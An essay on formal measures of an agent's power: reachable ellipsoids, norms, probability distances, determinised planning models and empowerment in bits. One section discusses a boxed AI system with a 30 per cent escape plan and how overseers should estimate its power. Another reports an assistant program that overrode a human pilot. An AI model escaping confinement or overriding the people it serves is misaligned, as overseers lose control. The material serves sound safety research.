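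### The reachable ellipsoid of a linear system

We can compute the reachable set exactly when the world responds in proportion to what the agent does. Let xₜ be the state at time t and uₜ the agent's inputs, both vectors, and suppose that

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ.

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the inputs affect it. Applying this rule k times gives

xₖ = Aᵏx₀ + Aᵏ⁻¹Bu₀ + … + ABuₖ₋₂ + Buₖ₋₁.

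The first term is the default future z, the state reached if every input is zero. The other terms add up to the displacement v that the agent causes. If we stack the inputs into one vector u and place the matrices Aᵏ⁻¹B, …, AB, B side by side in one matrix C, then v = Cu.

With unlimited inputs the agent could go arbitrarily far along any direction it can influence. So suppose its effort, the sum of the squares of all its inputs, is at most 1. The controllability Gramian is the matrix

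W = CCᵀ = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + Aᵏ⁻¹BBᵀ(Aᵏ⁻¹)ᵀ,

where the raised T means that rows and columns change places. If W has an inverse, it tells us the least effort that produces a given displacement v. Consider the input u* = CᵀW⁻¹v. It does produce v, because Cu* = CCᵀW⁻¹v = v. Its effort is

‖u*‖² = vᵀW⁻¹CCᵀW⁻¹v = vᵀW⁻¹v.

Any other input with the same effect has the form u* + e, where Ce = 0. The vectors u* and e are at right angles, because their inner product is vᵀW⁻¹Ce = 0. By Pythagoras, the effort of u* + e is ‖u*‖² + ‖e‖², so no input with the same effect takes less effort than u*.

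The agent can therefore cause the displacement v exactly when vᵀW⁻¹v ≤ 1. These displacements form an ellipsoid centred on the default future. W stretches vectors along each axis of the ellipsoid by a factor called an eigenvalue, and half the length of that axis is the square root of the eigenvalue. If λ is the largest eigenvalue, the largest displacement has length √λ and the ellipsoid's diameter is 2√λ. The ellipsoid's volume is √(det W) times the volume of a ball of radius 1, where det W, the determinant, is the product of the eigenvalues.

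As an example, take two tanks of equal width, one draining into the other, and a pump that can add water to the upper tank or remove it. We record each level as its difference from normal. Every hour, half of any excess in the upper tank flows into the lower one, and half of the excess in the lower tank drains away. After one hour, the pump has affected only the upper tank, so the reachable set is a line segment with no area. After two hours,

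W = [1.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25],

with the semicolon separating the two rows. The determinant is 0.25 and the eigenvalues are about 1.31 and 0.19. The reachable set is an ellipse with a diameter of about 2.29 and an area of π × 0.5, or about 1.57.

The limit on effort also requires a norm on actions. If one agent works a pump and another works a gate, someone has to decide how much turning of the gate equals one unit of pumping before the two ellipsoids are comparable.

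### How units decide the ranking

Suppose states have two coordinates. Agent 1 can move the world by (3, 0) and agent 2 can move it by (0, 2). By the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares), these moves have lengths 3 and 2, so agent 1 has more power. If we double the scale of the second axis, agent 2's move becomes (0, 4) and agent 2 has more power, even though nothing about the world or the agents has changed.

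An ordinary choice of units can do this. If the first coordinate is depth in metres and the second is temperature in degrees Celsius, agent 1 leads by 3 to 2. A change of 2 degrees Celsius is a change of 3.6 degrees Fahrenheit, so in Fahrenheit agent 2 leads by 3.6 to 3.

Volume doesn't have this problem. Let M be an invertible matrix that converts old coordinates into new ones, and cut the reachable set R into tiny cubes. M turns each cube into a slanted box whose volume is |det M| times the original, wherever the cube lies. Adding up the boxes gives

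volume of MR = |det M| × volume of R.

Because M is invertible, |det M| is greater than zero. The change multiplies every agent's volume by this same factor, so the ranking of agents by volume and the ratios between their volumes stay the same.

The diameter offers no such guarantee. Suppose agent 1 can set the first coordinate within a range of 6 and the second within a range of 1, while agent 2 has ranges of 2 and 4. The next table doubles the scale of the second axis.

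| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter before | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Area before | 6 | 8 |
| Diameter after | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Area after | 12 | 16 |

Agent 2 has the larger area both times, but the order of the diameters reverses.

Although volume is stable in this way, it is zero for any agent who lacks control over one coordinate, because that agent's reachable set is flat. Suppose the model includes the exact shade of the gate as a third coordinate. An agent who can set the depth and temperature at will but cannot repaint the gate then has a volume of zero, the same as an agent who can do nothing. Volume therefore does badly on the earlier test of adding a detail that nobody cares about and giving only one agent control over it.

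A nonlinear change of coordinates can reverse the ranking of agents by volume or diameter. Suppose the reservoir is a trough with a V-shaped cross-section, so that the quantity of water is proportional to the square of the depth. One operator can choose any depth from 0 to 4 metres and another any depth from 7 to 10. In metres, the first has the longer range, 4 against 3. In quantity of water, in suitable units, the ranges run from 0 to 16 and from 49 to 100, so the second has the longer range, 51 against 16. With only one coordinate, the length of an interval is both its volume and its diameter, so both rankings reverse. This can happen because a nonlinear change stretches some parts of the space more than others, so it doesn't multiply every agent's measure by the same factor.

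The determinised verdict on the two original controllers is safer. The wide controller reaches every level that the exact one does, and under any metric a set's diameter is at least as large as that of any of its subsets.

Some measures use volume without distance. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks outcomes by an agent's preferences and finds the share of the outcome space that is at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved. The agent's score is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share, so an outcome in the best thousandth of the space scores about 10 bits. Linear changes of coordinates don't affect the share because it is a ratio of volumes. But the score measures how well the agent has done by its own preferences, so an agent whose only option happens to be excellent would also score highly.

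### Three norms and three verdicts

Even after everyone agrees on units, there are different ways to combine the coordinates. The 1-norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the 2-norm is the Euclidean length, and the maximum norm takes the largest single change. Suppose one agent can move the world by (5, 0) and another by (3, 4). The second agent moves it farther under the 1-norm (7 versus 5), the first moves it farther under the maximum norm (5 versus 4), and both move it a distance of 5 under the 2-norm.

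| Norm | Length of (5, 0) | Length of (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 5 | 7 |
| 2-norm | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum norm | 5 | 4 |

The second agent wins, ties or loses, depending on the norm. The 1-norm makes sense when changes add up, as costs do. The 2-norm suits positions in physical space, where rotating the axes should not change the distance. The maximum norm suits cases like safety inspections, where the worst reading decides the result.

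These disagreements have a limit. If states have n coordinates, the 1-norm of a vector is at least its maximum norm and at most n times as large, and the 2-norm always lies between them. So if one agent's diameter is more than n times another's in any of the three norms, it is also larger in the other two. With two coordinates, a lead of more than two to one is enough. With a million coordinates, the guarantee is of little use because it requires a lead of more than a million to one.

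### What could justify a norm

Physical units justify a norm within a single quantity, since ten metres is ten times one metre, but they don't determine how many degrees should count as much as one metre.

Money can supply such a rate. Suppose it costs 10,000 pounds to undo a change of one metre and 20,000 pounds to undo a change of one degree. Agent 1's move of 3 metres is then a change of 30,000 pounds, and agent 2's move of 2 degrees is a change of 40,000 pounds. But the tenth metre may cost more to undo than the first, and then doubling a change no longer doubles its size. Many things that matter to people have no price, and others, such as an extinct species, cannot be restored for any amount.

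We could also measure the distance between two states by the difference in the harm they do. Suppose that an empty reservoir, which leaves the town without drinking water, scores 100 on a scale of harm, while one metre scores 5 and ten metres scores 0. The wide controller then has a diameter of 100 and the exact one has a diameter of 95, so the wide controller's ten-to-one lead in metres almost disappears. Two different states that do equal harm would have a distance of zero, which breaks the second axiom of a metric. A bigger problem is that someone has to judge whose harm counts and how much, and many people hope a measure of power will let them avoid such judgements.

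One could also ask people how different two states are. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, doubt that the answers would be precise enough for a norm. In their example, most biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon do, but would be unlikely to agree that the difference is exactly twice as large.

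The difficulty is greatest when a state includes things with no common scale, such as the depth of a reservoir and whether an election takes place. If one agent can change the first more and another can change the second more, the choice of weights can put either one ahead, so the ranking depends mostly on the weights. This is Dahl's problem of comparing students in class with drivers at the kerb. *Gatlen Culp's Shortform* extends Dahl's definition to systems with several controllers, but lists the lack of principled comparisons across domains as one of the definition's structural limits. The ranking is independent of the weights only if one agent's range is at least as wide as the other's on every coordinate.

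### Distances without vectors

Displacement and diameter require only a metric. For example, we can define the distance between two arrangements of a warehouse as the smallest number of crates somebody must move to turn one into the other. This distance satisfies all four metric axioms, even though we can't meaningfully subtract one arrangement from another or double an arrangement.

Ranking agents by diameter doesn't require a metric. Bervoets and Gravel assume only that someone can order pairs of options by how different they are, without assigning numbers. They rank sets by their most dissimilar pair, which at the reservoir requires only the judgement that 0 and 10 metres differ more than 0 and 1 do. They also prove that this is the only transitive ranking that satisfies three conditions. Sets of two options must rank in order of how dissimilar the two options are. Adding options must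 never lower a set's rank. And if a set A is at least as diverse as the union of any two of the sets B, C and D, it must be at least as diverse as the union of all three.

This ranking still ignores differences between options outside the most dissimilar pair. In Bervoets and Gravel's example, walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, so having only those two options ranks equal to having a bicycle and a car as well. They suggest breaking such ties by comparing the second most dissimilar pairs, then the third, and so on. The wide controller would then at least rank above one that could reach only 0 and 10 metres.

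The simplest metric is all-or-nothing, with a distance of 1 between any two different states. It cannot come from a norm, because doubling a change leaves its size the same. It gives both controllers a diameter of 1. Van Hees proves that if the value of adding an option is supposed to reflect how far it is from the options already there, counting options is correct only when they are all equally far apart, as they are under this metric.

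Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a compromise that sorts options into the fewest possible groups of similar options and counts the groups. If levels within 2 metres of each other are similar, the wide controller has two groups and the exact controller has one. Van Hees objects that this measure still ignores degrees of similarity, since a blue train and a red bus make two groups, just as a blue train and a glass of red wine do.

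Van Hees looks for a ranking that takes account of how much options differ, and finds that some natural requirements contradict each other. The first is that all sets with a single option rank equally. The second is that when two sets rank equally, adding a new option helps more the further it is from the set, with distance measured to the set's nearest member. The third is that a set that already ranks higher than another stays higher when the same option is added to both, provided the option is at least as far from it as from the other set. These requirements conflict when the options are holidays of one, two, three and four weeks.

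The sets {1} and {4} rank equally. Three weeks is further from one week than from four, so adding it to both sets puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}. Two weeks is equally far from both of these sets, so adding it keeps {1, 2, 3} ahead of {2, 3, 4}. Adding the same options to {1} and {4} in the opposite order reverses the result. Two weeks puts {2, 4} ahead of {1, 2}, and three weeks then keeps {2, 3, 4} ahead of {1, 2, 3}, so no ranking meets all the requirements. Measuring the distance to the furthest member instead leads to a similar contradiction. Ranking sets by diameter avoids the contradiction only by breaking one of the requirements, since it makes {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} equal although {1, 3} is ahead of {3, 4}.

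### Distances between probability distributions

When an action can have several possible results, an agent effectively chooses a probability distribution over states. Distributions are lists of numbers, so we can subtract one from another and measure the length of the difference, even if the states are as different as a flood and an election.

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

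TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ × the sum over states s of |P(s) − Q(s)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0, when the distributions P and Q are identical, to 1, when no state is possible under both. It is half the 1-norm of P − Q, so doubling a change means shifting twice as much probability. Oberman measures an AI adviser's power by how far, in total variation, it can shift the occupancy measure from its default. He uses a bound on how much such a shift can change an expected score. If a score, such as harm, always lies between 0 and 100, and the total variation distance is 0.3, the expected score can change by at most 30.

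Total variation does not depend on which states the probability moves between. A reservoir that is certainly empty is at a distance of 1 both from one that certainly holds 1 metre of water and from one that certainly holds 10.

The Wasserstein distance restores the difference by building on a metric between states. Imagine the probability as sand lying on the states, and let the cost of moving some of it be the amount times the distance. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of turning P into Q:

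W₁(P, Q) = min over transport plans of the sum over pairs of states (x, y) of π(x, y) × d(x, y),

where a transport plan π gives the amount of probability π(x, y) that moves from x to y. Between a reservoir that is certainly empty and one that is equally likely to hold 0 or 10 metres, the total variation distance is 0.5 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 × 10 = 5. With the all-or-nothing metric, where every move costs the same, the two distances are identical.

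The Wasserstein distance can also be interpreted in terms of goals, because it equals the largest difference that replacing P with Q can make to the expected value of any score that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. An agent who can move the world a long way in Wasserstein distance can therefore make a large difference to someone whose interests vary smoothly with the state. Moving it a long way in total variation can also make a large difference to someone, but perhaps only to a person who cares intensely about a centimetre's difference in the water level. In the reservoir example, the two distances rank the controllers in opposite orders once the model includes the wide controller's misses.

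## Representing uncertainty about future states

The wide controller's ten-to-one lead in diameter came from a determinised model, which ignores the controller's misses. Before including those misses, the builder has to decide what the model's probabilities represent, because the same number can represent different kinds of uncertainty.

Suppose the labels have fallen off the exact controller's two buttons. An inspector thinks each button is equally likely to set the water to 0 metres or to 1 metre. These odds fit three situations:

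- A random mechanism picks the level after the operator presses a button, so nobody could know the result beforehand.
- The wiring is fixed, but the operator doesn't know which button is which.
- The wiring is fixed and the operator knows it. Only the inspector doesn't.

With the random mechanism, the operator has no control over the level and could not gain any by learning more. An operator who doesn't know the wiring has no control yet, but would have complete control after reading the wiring diagram. An operator who knows the wiring already has complete control. The total variation distance between the lotteries the operator can knowingly choose is 0, 0 and 1 in these three cases. The inspector would write down the same probabilities in each case, so we can't compute the operator's power from them without knowing whether they describe chance in the world, the operator's ignorance of the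 wiring, or the inspector's ignorance of the operator.

### Four ways to treat chance

If everyone knows the lotteries, the only remaining uncertainty is chance. A measure can then use every state with positive probability, the most likely state, the expected state or the whole distribution. The table shows the result of each treatment for the two controllers and for a wide controller jammed on its 10-metre setting, so that its operator has no choice.

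| Treatment of chance | Wide | Exact | Jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter of all levels with positive probability | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Diameter of the most likely levels | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Diameter of the expected levels | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest Wasserstein distance between lotteries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest total variation distance between lotteries | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

Counting every state with positive probability overstates power because it treats accidents as options. This is why the jammed controller scores 10. Similarly, if every dam has a one-in-a-million chance of bursting, this method counts a flood among every dam operator's options.

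Using the most likely state avoids that mistake, but it treats the most likely result as certain and all others as impossible. This can overstate power. If the wide controller hit its intended level with probability 0.34 and each of the others with probability 0.33, its diameter would still be 10, although the choice of setting would hardly matter. The method can also understate power, because an action that succeeds 49 times in 100 would count as one that never succeeds.

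The most likely state also depends on how finely the builder describes the states. Suppose that whenever the water reaches 10 metres, the gate takes one of four colours at random. The setting aimed at 10 metres then gives each coloured version a probability of 0.15, while 0 metres and 1 metre keep 0.2 each. No version of "10 metres" is the most likely result of any setting, so the wide controller's diameter falls from 10 to 1. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) reports this problem in automated planning, where the result people expect sometimes splits into several unlikely ones that differ only in irrelevant features, such as whether an object is upright.

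The expected state is the average of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The wide controller's settings have expected levels of 2.2, 2.6 and 6.2 metres, which gives a range of 4. None of these levels can occur, and many states can't be averaged, such as an election taking place and not taking place. Averaging also hides control over risk. If one setting produces 5 metres with certainty and another produces 0 or 10 metres on a coin toss, both have an expected level of 5, so the diameter is 0, although the Wasserstein distance between the two lotteries is 5. When the distance between states comes from a norm, two expected states are never further apart than their lotteries are in Wasserstein distance, so using expected states can understate power relative to that distance but never overstate it.

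Keeping the whole distribution fits Tarsney's informal idea that an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. We can describe the wide controller as following its setting with probability 0.4 and otherwise picking one of the three levels at random. When set to 10 metres, it produces 10 metres with probability 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6 and each other level with probability 0.2. The random part is the same for every setting, so it cancels when we subtract one lottery from another, and every distance between two settings is 0.4 times its value in the determinised model. The diameter shrinks from 10 metres to 4, and from 1 to 0.4 in total variation.

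The wide controller thus still ranks above the exact controller only if its determinised diameter is more than 2.5 times as large. This is easily true when levels are measured in metres. But suppose we measure them by harm avoided, with the empty reservoir at 0, one metre at 1 and ten metres at 1.5, because the first metre prevents more harm than the next nine. The wide controller then scores higher in the determinised model, by 1.5 to 1, but the exact controller scores higher under the Wasserstein distance, by 1 to 0.6.

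Oberman's model of an AI adviser has the same structure as the wide controller. With probability ε the person follows the adviser's message, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. The adviser's largest one-step effect, in total variation, is ε times what it would be if the person always obeyed. But small effects can add up over many steps. Oberman uses a standard bound for rewards between 0 and 1, which says that if two processes never differ by more than κ in total variation in a single step, their values differ by at most κ/(1 − γ)². With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the bound is 100, which is also the largest value any policy could have, so under this bound an influence of one per cent per step guarantees nothing about the long run.

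A measure can also favour reliability explicitly. Heitzig and Potham take the probability with which a person can attain each possible goal, raise it to a power ζ greater than 1, and add up the results. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1 + 1 = 2. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, scores 4 × (½)^ζ, which is 1 if ζ = 2. With ζ = 1 the two people would tie. A larger ζ gives less weight to outcomes that a person can attain only with some probability. Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1 to give a machine that maximises the measure an incentive to reduce people's uncertainty.

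### When a determinised model is good enough

Determinised models are much easier to compute with, and researchers in automated planning have tested how far they can be trusted. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that removes the probabilities from a problem, plans as if nothing could go wrong, and follows the plan until something unexpected happens, then makes a new plan from there. This simple program won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, where most of the other entrants used methods designed for MDPs.

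The winning version assumed that each action always has its most likely result. A later version treated each possible result as a separate action the planner could choose, and so counted every state with positive probability as available. Both did well at stacking blocks, where a failed move can be repeated. Both failed most trials of problems with dead ends, states from which the goal cannot be reached, because the most-likely version ignored accidents and the all-results version planned as if it could choose the luckier result. In a travel problem, the all-results version succeeded in every trial and the most-likely version in none, because the goal could not be reached through the most likely results alone.

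These competitions tested success at given goals, but the same conditions matter for a measure of power. Suppose the operator of the wide controller could try again every morning and stop once the water reached the right level. The chance of success within five mornings would be 1 − 0.4⁵, about 0.99, so the determinised model would be nearly right. In the original example, the water settles permanently after one attempt, so every miss is a dead end and the determinised model does badly.

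Sometimes the best simplification of a planning problem is a pessimistic one. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, discuss a driving problem in which each move may cause a flat tyre and only some places have spares. A planner that assumes a flat tyre after every move finds the only route with a spare at every stop, which is the best policy for the original problem. In general, though, determinised plans can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, as Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) note in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*. They propose a compromise in which the model counts exceptional results and uses the full probabilities until a fixed number have occurred, then treats further exceptions as impossible.

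A determinised model also leaves out the value of backups. *POrTAL* (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on the kitchen table. A determinised planner sends the robot straight to the desk and, if the cup isn't there, back to the kitchen, when it could have checked the table on the way. Measures of power have the same problem. Running the earlier pump at full speed breaks it with probability 0.1 each day, so without repairs it survives ten days with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A repair kit makes a large difference to what the operator can guarantee, but in a determinised model the pump never breaks, so operators with and without a kit get the same score.

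A determinised model is good enough for ranking positions if the intended results are likely, misses are easy to correct and the positions have similar backups. It is also good enough if one position's lead is too large for misses to reverse, as with the wide controller's lead in metres.

### Spread is not control

Measuring how much the future varies is often easier than working out how much of the variation an agent causes. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to help people without guessing their goals, by rewarding the assistant for increasing the person's control over their surroundings. Computing empowerment was too slow for training with real people, so *AvE* used the variance of final states under random actions as a proxy.

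For the wide controller, this variance is about 20.2 with or without the misses, because the water ends up at each level a third of the time either way. It would still be about 20.2 if somebody cut the wires, so that the settings did nothing and the water ended up at one of the three levels at random.

The law of total variance separates the part that comes from the choice of setting from the part that doesn't:

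Var(level) = Var(expected level for each setting) + average of Var(level for a given setting).

The expected levels of 2.2, 2.6 and 6.2 metres have a variance of about 3.2, which comes from the operator's choice. The remaining 17.0 of the total variance is noise. Cutting the wires reduces the variance from the operator's choice to zero and raises the noise variance to 20.2. For the exact controller, the whole variance of 0.25 comes from the operator's choice. The proxy is therefore about 81 times as large for the wide controller as for the exact one, while the variance from the operator's choice is only 13 times as large.

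Du and colleagues state that their proxy assumes noise is the same in every state and small compared with the effects of actions. Equal noise would add the same amount to every position's variance, so it would not change the ranking. At the reservoir, the noise is 17.0 for one controller and zero for the other, the kind of case Du and colleagues list as a limitation.

The proxy worked fairly well in their experiments. In one simulation, four heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. An assistant that tried to infer the goal, treating every square as a possible goal, got the person there in 50 per cent of trials. Assistants that used the proxy or counted reachable states succeeded every time, although the person took 6.7 steps on average with the proxy and 4.8 with the count. When the person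 started in a corner, the proxy's success rate was 99 per cent, because its inaccuracy occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

In a second experiment, twenty people flew a simulated lunar lander with a program that could change their commands. Adding the proxy to the program's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent. When Du and colleagues gave the proxy too much weight, the program tended to override the pilot and hover, which keeps many final positions open whether or not the pilot can choose among them.

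*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes another proxy, from 2022, that depends only on a person's states, not their actions. The paper measures how much influence a bystander loses when an assistant helps somebody else. Like empowerment, its measure uses the link between the bystander's actions and later states. A bystander's future could be as varied as before but depend less on what the bystander does.

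Anyone can test whether a measure counts mere uncertainty as power by keeping the distribution of final states the same, removing the effect of the agent's actions on it, and computing the measure again. The result should be zero. Oberman makes this a formal requirement, so an adviser whose messages have no effect has exactly zero power. Total variation and Wasserstein distances between the agent's lotteries pass this test, but the variance of final states and the number of states with positive probability fail it.

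### What the agent does not know

An ordinary MDP makes every policy available to every agent. If a lock has 1,000 possible codes and only 583 works, the policy "enter 583" opens it, so in such a model anyone standing at the door has the power to open it. But a person who doesn't know the code has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it on one try. With one try allowed, the total variation distance between trying the lock and walking away is 1 for someone who knows the code and 0.001 for someone who doesn't. Turner and colleagues make the same point with a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket but few people would call that a power to win.

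The solution is to put the correct code into the state and hide it from the agent. This makes the model partially observable, meaning that a policy may depend only on what the agent has observed. If all the codes are equally likely, any first entry has a one in a thousand chance of being correct.

How much it matters that a person doesn't know a lock's code depends on what happens after a wrong guess. If the lock has 1,000 possible codes and allows unlimited attempts at ten seconds each, anyone can open it within three hours. If it jams after three wrong codes, a stranger's chance of opening it is 3 in 1,000.

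The unlabelled buttons show that ignorance can remove control entirely. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani distinguish a measure computed separately for each situation from one based on the average effect of each action across all situations. For an operator who doesn't know the wiring, each button has the same average effect, so the measure based on averages is zero. The measure computed separately for each wiring indicates complete control under either one, but it is right only for an operator who can tell the wirings apart.

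If a measure of power never falls when options are added, ignoring what the agent doesn't know can only overstate its power, because the policies an agent can follow with what it knows are a subset of all policies. Ignoring this also distorts comparisons over time. If a score already assumes that a person can enter the code to a lock, telling them the code doesn't change the score, and neither does lying to them about it. An assistant that maximised such a score would have no reason to tell people the truth. Heitzig and Potham make their measure depend on what a person knows, partly so that a machine maximising it will share information.

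The theorems about POWER don't address this problem. Writing as TurnTrout, Turner notes that they do not cover the partially observable case.

### Actions an agent could take and actions it can find

Even an agent that knows all the facts may not find the best plan, like a chess beginner who can see the whole board. In a talk published on LessWrong, TurnTrout gave a more extreme example, in which a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate them all, since human brains are not secure systems. The best policy for almost any goal would begin with those twitches, so a measure based on best policies would rate you as quite powerful.

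Turner's favoured solution was to imagine a learning algorithm about as capable as a human, which takes a history of observations and a goal and produces a policy. Your power is then how well this algorithm would do on average across many goals. Ben Pace, in the audience, objected that this leaves most of the problem unsolved, because he didn't know how to define which solutions a human can find. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or search time, but said "I don't have clean answers for this yet".

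Daniel Filan also objected that a program trained to play a video game doesn't obviously have a place where one could insert another goal, so it may make no sense to ask how well it would pursue one. Turner agreed that this was a problem for implementing the measure, but defended the idea for now as a way of understanding what people mean by power.

Turner and colleagues formalise the idea with a function that maps each reward function to the best policy the agent knows about. POWER computed from these policies can rank positions differently from ordinary POWER. In a slightly simplified version of their example, an agent can be in one of two rooms, each with an enormous number of buttons. In the left room, half the buttons lead to one outcome and half to another. In the right room, one button leads to one outcome, another button to a second, and the rest to a third. If each outcome has an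 independent random reward between 0 and 1, the average results are as follows.

| What the agent can find | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it presses buttons at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only outcomes that many buttons lead to | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Every outcome | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that has explored for a while does better in the left room, but one that knows every button does better in the right room. An agent can therefore gain power without moving, just by learning to make better plans.

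Too many options can also make it harder to find the right one. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. If a person wants exactly one of k options, the chance of picking it is e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With ζ = 2, the person's score is k times the square of this chance, which is highest when k is e^β − 1. For β = 3, this is about 19 options, and the person gets what they want about 53 per cent of the time and scores 5.3. With 1,000 options, they succeed about 2 per cent of the time and score 0.4, even though a measure that only counted options would rank this case much higher.

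People can lose the ability to find a plan while the plan remains possible. Oberman describes someone who, after a year of following an assistant's driving directions, can't reconstruct the route alone. The roads haven't changed, so a measure based on possible routes would show no loss. Oberman's index captures the growing habit of following advice, but he acknowledges that it leaves out the decline in the person's unassisted skill because it compares them with a fixed baseline.

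### Expected and realised gains of power

The inspector at the reservoir does not know how the buttons are wired, but the operator may. If the inspector treats this uncertainty as chance and averages each button's results over the two possible wirings, both buttons look the same, and even a fully informed operator appears to have no control. It is better to compute the operator's power under each wiring separately and then average, which gives 1. Averaging the lotteries first can never give a larger diameter than averaging the diameters, because differences in opposite directions cancel. Treating the measurer's ignorance as chance therefore tends to understate power.

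Even the correct average can mislead when the possible scores are far apart. Suppose a guard thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a visitor knows the code to the lock. The visitor's expected score is about 0.1, but the actual score is either 1 or 0.001, and a guard protecting a vault would want to know that it could be 1. Pace pointed out a similar problem with AI systems, since people don't know which plans various systems can find, or at what point a system becomes able to take much more control.

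At the same talk, Rob Miles asked how power can change over time. An AI system confined to a "box" seems to gain power when it gets out, but Miles asked whether it already has that power if it has a good plan for escaping. Turner replied that a power-maximising agent with consistent beliefs doesn't necessarily expect its power to increase. He appealed to the conservation of expected evidence, the principle that a consistent believer can't expect new evidence to push a belief in a particular direction.

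Suppose the system's escape plan works with probability 0.3 and it gets only one attempt. If we measure its power by its best chance of escaping, its power is 0.3 before the attempt. Afterwards its power is 1 if the plan worked and 0 if it failed, so the expected value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The expected gain from the attempt is therefore zero, even though a successful escape raises the system's power by 0.7.

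The same holds for any goal of reaching some final state. Let V(s) be the agent's best chance of reaching it from state s. Then

V(s) = max over actions of the expected value of V(next state).

The best action keeps the expected value of V the same, and any other action lowers it. If we average V over many goals, an action that is best for some may be worse for others, so the expected average either stays the same or falls. In this sense, an agent that seeks power chooses the action that lowers the expected average the least.

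Measures that give less weight to the distant future can rise predictably, even though the agent could have planned its whole route at the start. With a discount factor γ and no reward along the way, the best action multiplies the expected value of V by 1/γ at each step, because the goal gets closer. A count of the states reachable within five steps can also rise as an agent walks to a crossroads.

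Agents that don't plan perfectly can also be surprised by their own gains. Turner gave the example of an agent in the box that thinks getting out is too hard, and then someone opens it. Observers are often surprised by other agents' power in the same way. If overseers believe the boxed system has no way out, they will estimate its power at 0. When they discover the plan, they should raise their estimate to 0.3, even if the system has not yet done anything.

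## Measuring control in bits: empowerment

Empowerment is based on how much an observer could learn about an agent's choice of action by looking only at the result. It takes account of every option and how reliable each one is, whereas the largest distance between lotteries depends on only two of an operator's options, and a count of options does not include their reliability.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

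Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a state S takes each value s with probability p(s), its entropy is

H(S) = −(the sum over s of p(s) × log₂ p(s)).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, three equally likely water levels have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and a result that is certain has 0 bits. Levels with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have about 1.37 bits, less than three equally likely ones, because an observer can guess the level correctly more often.

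Let A be the operator's action, and let H(S | A) be the average uncertainty about the state that remains for somebody who knows the action. The mutual information between action and state is the difference that this knowledge makes:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

If the operator of the wide controller uses its three settings equally often, all three levels are equally likely, so H(S) is 1.58 bits. Knowing the setting still leaves 1.37 bits of uncertainty about the level, so the mutual information is about 0.21 bits.

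Mutual information depends on the operator's habits. If the operator always picks the same setting, it is zero, however good the controller is. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any distribution over actions can produce:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

The name comes from communications engineering, where A is the signal someone sends over a noisy line and S is the signal that arrives. Capacity is the highest rate at which messages can be sent reliably. If an operator used water levels to send messages downstream, each use of the exact controller could carry the answer to one yes-or-no question. With the wide controller, each answer would take nearly five uses on average, even with the best error-correcting code.

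### From actions to sensors

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, applied this idea to an agent and its surroundings. The agent's actions are the signal it sends, the world is the noisy line, and the agent's own sensors are the receiver. If aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and s is what the agent senses just after the last one, its n-step empowerment is

E = max over p(aⁿ) of the sum over aⁿ and s of p(aⁿ) × p(s | aⁿ) × log₂ [p(s | aⁿ) / p(s)],

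where p(s) is the overall probability of sensing s. This is the channel capacity from action sequences to sensor readings, written out in full.

Assume that the reservoir's operator can see the water level. Using every setting equally often is optimal for both controllers, because their settings are equally reliable.

| Controller | Determinised model | With misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1.58 bits | 0.21 bits |
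| Exact | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Wide, jammed on one setting | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The wide controller has more empowerment than the exact controller in the determinised model, but once the model includes the wide controller's misses, the exact controller has almost five times as much. The wide controller would overtake it if each setting hit its level about 90 per cent of the time. It could never score higher on total variation, because the exact controller already has the maximum distance of 1 and that measure doesn't count a third option.

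The standard definition assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. This matters when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the operator of the wide controller must choose a setting on the first morning, and on each of the next four mornings can either choose again or leave the water alone. If the operator plans all five mornings in advance, only the last setting used affects the final level, so empowerment stays at 0.21 bits. An operator who looks at the water each morning can stop when it is at the right level, and the 99 per cent success rate found earlier gives about 1.49 bits.

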